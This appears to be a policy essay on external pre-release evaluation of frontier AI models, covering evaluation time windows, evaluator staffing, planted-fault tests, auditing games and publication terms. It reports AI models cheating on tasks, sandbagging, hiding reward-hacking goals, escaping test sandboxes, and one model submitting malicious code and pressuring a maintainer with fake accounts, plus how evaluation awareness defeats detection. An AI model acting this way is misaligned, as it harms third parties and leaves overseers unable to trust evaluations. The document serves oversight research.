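Trials of larger payments at journals suggest that paying reviewers makes them somewhat more willing to review. For six months, *Critical Care Medicine* alternated between offering reviewers $250 and offering nothing. Cotton and colleagues (2025) reported that 206 of the 414 people offered money completed a review (49.8%), compared with 127 of the 301 offered nothing (42.2%). Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner, and editors rated them about the same as unpaid ones. At the unpaid rate, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, so the $51,500 in payments produced about 31 extra reviews, at about $1,650 each.

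A second journal, *Biology Open*, paid £220 a review to people who had agreed in advance to reply within days. First decisions took under five working days on average, compared with more than five weeks through the usual process. The reviewers' advance commitment, rather than the payment, may explain most of the difference.

All of these journals paid people for taking part or for being quick, and people did what they were paid to do. None of the journals paid for finding errors. Gujarat's bonus for accurate pollution readings comes closest to that, and it required someone to take the readings again.

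### How long outsiders have with a model

Shortening the reviewers' deadline from six weeks to four did no visible harm at the *Journal of Public Economics*, because a review takes about five hours and the paper sits waiting for most of the time a reviewer has it. AI evaluators, by contrast, may work on a model every day they have it, so a shorter deadline would reduce the amount of work they can do.

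In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that outside testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives later examples and contrasts them with the European code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

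| Model | Date | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | Up to 6 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some others | Under a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, AISI | Under a week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
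| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The table includes only published figures, so it can't establish a trend. Still, every 2026 window in it is at most half as long as the European benchmark, even though the models are far more capable than GPT-4 was.

### What evaluators left undone

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with less than about three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model use tools, or re-run tests that failed. Skipping any of these steps can make a model look weaker than it is, because a test that breaks halfway through looks much like one the model could not pass.

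METR (2026) had ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it used for a small number of its own tests. This was a sensible use of the time, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, the company under evaluation. That evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview with an employee.

METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 and called the evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties. These are among the questions a reader would most want answered on hearing that METR had "evaluated" the model. In June, METR had already said that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

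Sometimes interpreting the results is harder than running the tests. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

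Extra days might have let METR close the loopholes and run the tasks again, though a capable model may find new loopholes. More time alone would not answer some other questions. METR pointed out that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't show whether training is teaching models to evade a company's monitors, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

Testing a fix also takes time, which the schedule may not allow. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version of the safeguards. More time might not have made verification possible in this case, but if testing ends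 after the first round of attacks, the public has to take the developer's word that the fix works.

### The people who do the work

The specialist evaluators are small organisations and, as in peer review, much of the load falls on very few people. METR's website names 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. Between 1 September and 20 November 2026, METR published three pre-release evaluations, two reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk report, an attack on OpenAI's monitoring, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a study of public models. That study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lists 11 contributors.

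A small team can do valuable work on a narrow question. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks (about 15 person-days) attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a team auditing a whole developer must mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. Taken literally, this would rule out every existing evaluator. A weaker but more useful rule is that a team with no security engineer should not draw conclusions about security. Chiodo also said that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people, which takes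 up the developer's time as well as the auditor's.

Money has become less of an obstacle, at least for METR. In late 2025, METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. It later raised $71 million in commitments, nearly five times that total, though the money may have to last several years. Hiring is harder because METR competes directly with AI companies for researchers and cannot offer them shares in a fast-growing developer. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) also describes policymakers increasingly turning to evaluators, so more clients will compete for the same few people.

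The journal trials suggest that better pay would probably persuade more qualified people to take the work, which matters a lot when the pool is this small, but would not by itself make them find more flaws. Paying a bonus for each flaw might do that, but it would also reward false alarms unless somebody checked the findings.

### What fits into 60 working days

Suppose six evaluators have access to a model for two working weeks, which gives them 60 person-days. The estimates below are illustrative and don't come from any evaluator. They assume a team that already has a set of tests, loses no days to illness or other projects, and never waits for the developer.

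| Task | Person-days | Done in two weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up accounts, secure machines and software | 6 | Yes |
| Adapt existing tests to the new model | 10 | Yes |
| Run them, and find the prompts and tools that bring out its best work | 18 | Yes |
| Read transcripts for cheating, refusals and awareness of the test | 14 | Yes |
| Write the report and settle questions of confidentiality | 12 | Yes |
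| Build harder tests where the old ones are too easy | 25 | No |
| Attack the safeguards | 15 | No |
| Read internal documents and interview staff | 12 | No |
| Have a second person repeat surprising results | 10 | No |
| Test the developer's fixes | 6 | No |
| **Total** | **128** | **60 done, 68 left out** |

The team finishes a respectable capability evaluation and writes a report. It does not know whether the safeguards work, and if the model passes every existing test, the team cannot say how much more the model could do. Another team might attack the safeguards and skip something else, but any choice leaves out more than half the list.

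The whole list would take six people about 22 working days, slightly more than the European benchmark. Twelve people could not do it in 11 days, because some tasks have to wait for others. The team must build a test before running it, and must find a weakness through an attack before checking a fix. Tests of long tasks also take time to run. If a model works on one project for three days and the team notices a fault in the setup on the third, it has lost about a third of a two-week window.

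AI agents can now do much of this work, particularly the coding and the first reading of transcripts. If they halved the time spent building, adapting, running and repeating tests and reading transcripts, the total would fall from 128 person-days to about 90, which is still 50% more than the team has. The evaluators would also need to consider which model to use, since a model from the same developer might share the blind spots of the one they are testing.

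### The cost of waiting

Developers have good reasons to object to longer windows. Delaying a release can lose them a lot of revenue, give competitors time to get ahead, and keep something useful from users. It can also cause harm if the new model is safer than the one it replaces or helps defenders find security holes. Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations take more of the developer's staff time, and that a model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test the wrong version.

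Frequent releases make this worse. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. If each evaluation had been given 20 business days, the second would have had to begin before the first finished. It makes sense to reserve long evaluations for big jumps in capability and give minor updates short ones, provided the developer alone does not decide which updates are minor.

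Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the evaluators' work. In an invented example, a release would add $10 million a day in sales, so two more weeks of waiting would postpone $140 million in sales. Sixty person-days of expert work at $2,000 a day would cost $120,000. At anything like this ratio, a developer should be glad to pay for extra people or an earlier start if either shortens the delay.

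Outside evaluators could start earlier because developers already test models during training. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it generally evaluates several snapshots, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It ran most of those evaluations in-house, but outsiders could follow the same schedule. METR has come close to doing so. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using what it elsewhere calls an early snapshot, and the summary appeared on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later.

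In the staffing example, the team could set up its software, adapt its tests, build harder ones, read documents and interview staff before the final version of the model existed. Those tasks take 53 of the 128 person-days. The other 75 would take six people about 13 working days at the end, instead of 22. The developer would have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model weeks earlier, which carries a security risk, and the evaluators would have to repeat some tests if late training changed the model. But the developer could then complete the full evaluation while holding the release for less than three weeks.

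## Measuring what the evaluator misses

An evaluator's report that it found no serious faults means little unless readers know how often the evaluator catches such faults when they exist. Measuring that requires planting a known number of faults, as the *BMJ* did to test its reviewers, or having a second team repeat the work, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

### How to plant a fault

The person running the test chooses faults serious enough to matter under the developer's own safety policy. To test an evaluation of a model, they can train a copy of the model to misbehave in certain situations. To test a review of a company's monitoring, they can add an invented incident to a copy of the logs. Errors in a written argument are the easiest to plant. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely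 on the company's internal report. Testing such a review would require only a copy of the report altered to contain a wrong figure or a conclusion that no longer follows from the evidence.

The tester then has to confirm that each planted fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a public collection of models with planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an evaluator who reported nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

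Evaluators can know that the tester sometimes plants faults, but they shouldn't know when, how many or what kind. The few people who have the list of planted faults must reveal it before anyone acts on the findings, or an invented fault could delay a real release. They should also write down beforehand what counts as finding each fault, because it is tempting afterwards to credit a vague remark that is roughly right.

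Finally, the test needs clean cases, so that an evaluator can't score well by objecting to everything.

### Searching for hidden objectives

The closest AI experiments are auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group looks for it. In an influential 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

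Every team in that game was examining a faulty model, so nobody could raise a false alarm about a clean one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added clean models, and the results were much worse. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests than they could have, and the other three were sound but had odd, harmless habits. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, but not train them.

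They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three clean models sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Labeling every model a sandbagger would also have gotten two right.

One encouraging result of the experiment was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full ability. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to measure its full ability more than to explain why its earlier score was low.

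Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to allow many more trials. It consists of 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 searched each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every search with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

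With ordinary conversation alone, the agent named the right behaviour in 35.5% of searches. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of searches on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A current model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5.

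Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real evaluator who made ten allegations, nine of them wrong, would soon lose the developer's attention. AuditBench also includes no models without planted behaviours, so it can't measure a false alarm rate, and there is reason to expect a high one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that an ordinary model sometimes invented a hidden goal when pressed to reveal one. Its answers matched one of AuditBench's planted behaviours 9% of the time and another 6.5% of the time, although neither had been planted in it.

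### A test of a working audit

Anthropic tested a version of the audit it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without that training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each round. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify all five models.

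The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. Coin flips would get all five right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but those flags were lost when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores.

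| Experiment | Who searched | Faulty models identified | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward hacking, 2025 | 4 human teams, one faulty model | By 3 teams of 4 | No clean models |
| Sandbagging, before training was allowed | 1 human team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| AuditBench, conversation only | AI agent | In 35.5% of searches | No clean models |
| AuditBench, best tool | AI agent | In 58.0% of searches | No clean models |
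| Saboteurs at Anthropic | 1 researcher with an AI auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Saboteurs at Anthropic | AI auditor alone | 1 of 3 | — |

The AuditBench agent also overlooked evidence it already had. One planted behaviour made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Better tools for producing evidence may therefore improve detection less than they improve the evidence, because someone still has to read the strangest transcripts and work out what they mean.

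### How much a score proves

Most of these experiments are too small to give a reliable detection rate. If an evaluator finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 36% to 81%. If it finds 60 of 100, the interval still runs from about 50% to 70%.

An evaluator with a perfect score may also miss faults. One who misses 14% of faults like these has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so after a score of 20 out of 20, the tester can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, the evaluator would have to find 59 out of 59.

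By the same calculation, Anthropic's detection of all three saboteurs is compatible with missing up to 63% of such saboteurs, and its lack of false alarms on two models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues write that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates. AuditBench is much larger, with 896 searches for each set of tools, but those searches cover only 14 behaviours. Repeating them gives more evidence about how well the tools find those behaviours, but little about how well they would find others.

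Even a rough detection rate helps a reader interpret a favourable report. Suppose one release in five has a serious flaw, and the evaluator wrongly flags 10% of sound releases. If it detects 36% of flaws, a release that passes still has a 15% chance of being flawed. If it detects 81%, the chance is 5%. An evaluator that found 12 of 20 planted flaws could have a detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, so its approval should lower a reader's estimate from 20% to somewhere between 5% and 15%, a range the reader couldn't work out without knowing something about the detection rate.

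### What two teams can reveal

Two independent teams can compare the faults they found to estimate how many real ones they both missed, without anyone planting faults. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults. If so, its 10 faults imply a total of about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16 different faults, which leaves about four that neither has seen.

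The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the teams had five faults in common instead of six, the estimate would be 24 faults in total, with seven unseen. If they had seven in common, it would be about 17 in total, with about two unseen. False alarms raise the estimate because two teams rarely make the same mistake, so each mistake usually lengthens one list without adding to the overlap.

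Shared blind spots lower the estimate, and they are the bigger danger. Suppose the model has another 20 faults that neither team's methods can detect. The teams would still find 12 and 10 faults, with six in common, and estimate that four remained, when the real number was 24. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. A high estimate should worry the developer, but a low one is reassuring only if the teams work in very different ways.

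The teams also have to examine the same thing. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators mostly examine different things, so their lists of findings would hardly overlap even if each team were excellent.

### The fourth incident

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking exercises.

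In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set of runs with internet access that the first search had left out. Anthropic scanned these runs and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In the four-step chain, the first search failed on scope. The fourth incident wasn't among the original 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it. METR did not find it either, but Anthropic's staff noticed the gap because they had to hand the records to an outsider. A count of METR's own findings would not include this benefit of outside evaluation.

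The fourth incident also bears on an earlier disagreement. In February, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The fourth incident, which was considerably more serious, was already in Anthropic's records by then.

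Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Those four incidents served as an accidental planted-error test because Anthropic knew they were there. The search found all four, but that result is compatible with missing up to 53% of similar incidents, and the people who designed the search already knew what these four looked like. The initial scan also set aside 98% of the transcripts, so Claude never reviewed any incident that left none of the expected signs. Anthropic could measure the search's miss rate with little effort by hiding 60 varied, invented incidents among the next set of transcripts and counting how many it finds.

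### When a model recognises the test

Errors planted in a manuscript are the same for every reader, but a model that recognises a test may not show its faults. This evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate even for diligent evaluators.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests that it doesn't recognise as tests. An evaluator who runs 300 such tests has a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those, the chance falls to 26%, and the evaluator would need 3,000 tests to get back to 95%. If the model recognises every test, the chance is zero however many the evaluator runs. A second team using similar tests would also find nothing, which would look like confirmation of the first result.

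An incident at AISI shows how hard it is to allow for this. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model began attacking a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI (2026) reported in October that the model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

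*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether that belief explained the attack. AISI's researchers replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone real. But when left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample, so an evaluator who judged the model by interviewing it would have missed the fault.

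Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs.

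Awareness can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would never do to real people. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Such a finding may still be a true detection, even though the model knew it was in a simulation. AISI's researchers advise against dismissing it, since Mythos 5 said much the same as Astra while attacking a real person.

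More realistic tests should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The models could not reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed instances of sabotage. AISI acknowledges that its methods might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when confident of success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

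### Are planted faults a fair test?

An evaluator with a low score could object that the planted faults were unlike real ones. Planted faults may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planted faults may also be harder to find, because someone designed them to stay hidden. Taylor and colleagues say this about their own sandbagging models, which they compare to the work of a malicious developer.

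No planted fault yet reproduces the most worrying kind, in which a model recognises tests and hides its aims. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model reliably evades audits by reasoning strategically about them. A high score on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would catch such a model.

Anthropic's experience illustrates how narrowly a score applies. In January 2026, its audit caught all three planted saboteurs. Later that year, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as it found in the hacking exercises. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The planted saboteurs worked against Anthropic, whereas the models in the hacking exercises recklessly pursued their assigned task, so a test using the saboteurs couldn't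 measure the chance of catching that recklessness.

A developer can reduce this problem by using faults that arose naturally. It could give evaluators an early checkpoint with a fault that its staff found and later fixed, without mentioning the fault. It could use records of old incidents the same way. These faults are realistic, but they include only those that someone has noticed. Planted faults are more useful for comparing evaluators than for estimating an absolute detection rate. If one team finds 15 of 20 planted faults and another finds five of the same 20 with the same access and time, the first team is probably better, even if all 20 faults were a little unrealistic.

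Evaluators may also train for the test. Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench's models and training data so that others could improve their methods, and practising on them is a sensible way to do that. But once a good score brings in business, evaluators have a reason to specialise in AuditBench's 14 behaviours. A scored test therefore needs new faults each time.

The hardest objection to answer is the amount of work involved. The sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or about six working days for each. At that pace, a test with 20 models would take 120 person-days, twice what six evaluators could work in two weeks before a release. The test would have to take place between releases, and it would need funding.

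Testing an evaluator on a company's own systems also requires the company's help, which evaluators may hesitate to ask for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced some of its judgements. But developers sometimes volunteer. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise in which a METR researcher attacked the company's internal monitoring. That exercise measured what Anthropic's monitors miss, and Anthropic could test METR in a similar way by hiding a few invented incidents in the records it gives METR.

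### Who could run the tests

A developer has the best materials for planting faults but shouldn't control the scoring. It could choose easy faults for a lenient evaluator it wanted to keep and near-impossible ones for a strict evaluator it wanted to discredit. It would be better for the developer to supply the models and records, and for an outside body to select the faults, keep the list and publish the results.

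Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could do this. It would be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies in the United States, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. If the body inspected only auditors' paperwork, it could become another ritual of the kind Michael Power described. Testing whether auditors find planted faults would give it firmer evidence.

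Government institutes already have some of the skills needed. AISI worked with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation, on the sandbagging game, and could run similar games for outside evaluators. It would need separate staff for this because it also evaluates models, and its evaluators would otherwise be grading their own work and that of their rivals.

The published experiments have not scored an outside organisation's evaluation of a real release. Anthropic tested its own audit, and the sandbagging game tested a team that stood in for evaluators.

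Evaluators can start measuring what they miss without a developer's permission. AuditBench runs on a model that anyone can download, and two organisations could each train ten new models, some with planted faults and some clean, and exchange them. Each could then publish, alongside its next evaluation, how many planted faults it had found and how many clean models it had wrongly flagged as faulty. This would not show how well either organisation worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

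## Getting unfavourable findings published

An evaluator who finds a fault normally tells the developer. But customers, legislators and other evaluators, who could press the developer to respond, may never hear of it. What they learn depends largely on the terms the evaluator accepted before starting work.

### Vetoes

The most restrictive of these terms is a publication veto, which lets a developer block a report entirely. OpenAI had one in August 2025, when its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, a condition METR disclosed. Writing on METR's behalf on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato later listed what was missing from the published version: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this material had affected METR's conclusions.

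Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review of its case on misalignment, but it removed nothing. This is to Anthropic's credit, and it means readers have the text METR wrote. They can't tell, however, whether METR would have written it differently if Anthropic had had no veto.

Vetoes do the most damage when nobody may disclose that a developer has used one. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reports, 40 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees 80 reports, 20 of them (25%) unfavourable, and cannot tell that the true share was 40%. If evaluators could announce each blocked report, readers would know that 20 were missing and could guess that they were unfavourable.

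Anthropic gave up this power in the embedded arrangement it announced that October. Akinai reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses, but according to EconoTimes it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

### Redactions that the evaluator may disclose

A redaction right is narrower than a veto, but it can still remove the evidence that makes a conclusion believable. METR says its approach is to secure, in return, the right to disclose whether the developer redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed.

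These disclosures let readers tell whether an argument is complete. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, adds that the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Readers can judge METR's reasoning in that report largely from the published text. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

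A disclosure of this kind may not reveal whether the redacted evidence made the company look safer or more dangerous. Evaluators could ask for the right to add one more sentence saying whether that evidence raised or lowered their estimate of the risk. Developers would sometimes object that even this gives away too much, but it would usually reveal far less than the evidence itself.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

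METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was a much harder test of these rules. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR could study internal training figures and unreleased models' benchmark results, and could question Anthropic's researchers. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

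Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, an estimate they called subjective.

METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

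Readers can check part of the argument. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, other assumptions about task difficulty put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the benchmark evidence could reasonably believe that research had hardly sped up.

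Readers cannot check why METR settled on two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is plausible, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

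Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. This is somewhat reassuring because McCandlish could see everything METR saw, but it would be more so if Anthropic had no stake in the answer. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower progress. A doubled pace might attract investors but worry regulators, so it isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have wanted a higher or lower estimate.

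Even with so much missing, the assessment revealed something that Anthropic's own report had obscured. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

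METR had done similar work on Anthropic's February report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that the company had cut from the public version. An evaluator that can't publish the missing evidence can still tell readers whether the omission is misleading.

### What employees tell evaluators

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has a separate rule for information from conversations with OpenAI employees, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding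 is unfavourable.

The rule has a sensible basis, because an employee may be mistaken or know about only part of a large project, and readers would give a lot of weight to a published remark from inside the company. But interviews are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down, which is the hardest information to establish independently. To request an attestation, Apollo also has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only four people work on the system, OpenAI may be able to work out who said it. Apollo could reduce this risk by submitting statements in batches, mixed with facts it had learned from documents.

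Readers should infer less from a refusal the more often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose one in five of the statements Apollo submits reveals a serious problem, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of those.

| Harmless statements that OpenAI also declines | Chance that a declined statement reveals a serious problem |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the last row, the reader learns nothing from a refusal, because the chance was already 20% before it. A company can therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing often. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI granted.

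### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees also have to consider what might happen to them. OpenAI dismissed safety and alignment researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. In a letter written after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni emphasised the fear that OpenAI's handling of the matter had caused among their former colleagues.

The two accounts are compatible. Since Korbak was METR's contact for the Hugging Face investigation, passing some information to METR was presumably part of the job. The disagreement may be about how much sharing was allowed, which an outsider can't judge without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Every AI company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But if employees don't know what they may share, the cautious ones will tell evaluators less than they are allowed to.

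A developer could fix much of this with a written policy that names the evaluators with whom staff may discuss a given subject, lists what remains off limits, and promises not to punish anyone for an honest mistake about those limits. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but an employee who has to consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question will probably not answer it.

### Silence, delay and the next invitation

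Evaluators' own confidentiality rules can also keep findings from the public. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. Staff may make specific points that public information supports, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no company is close to a particular capability. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion.

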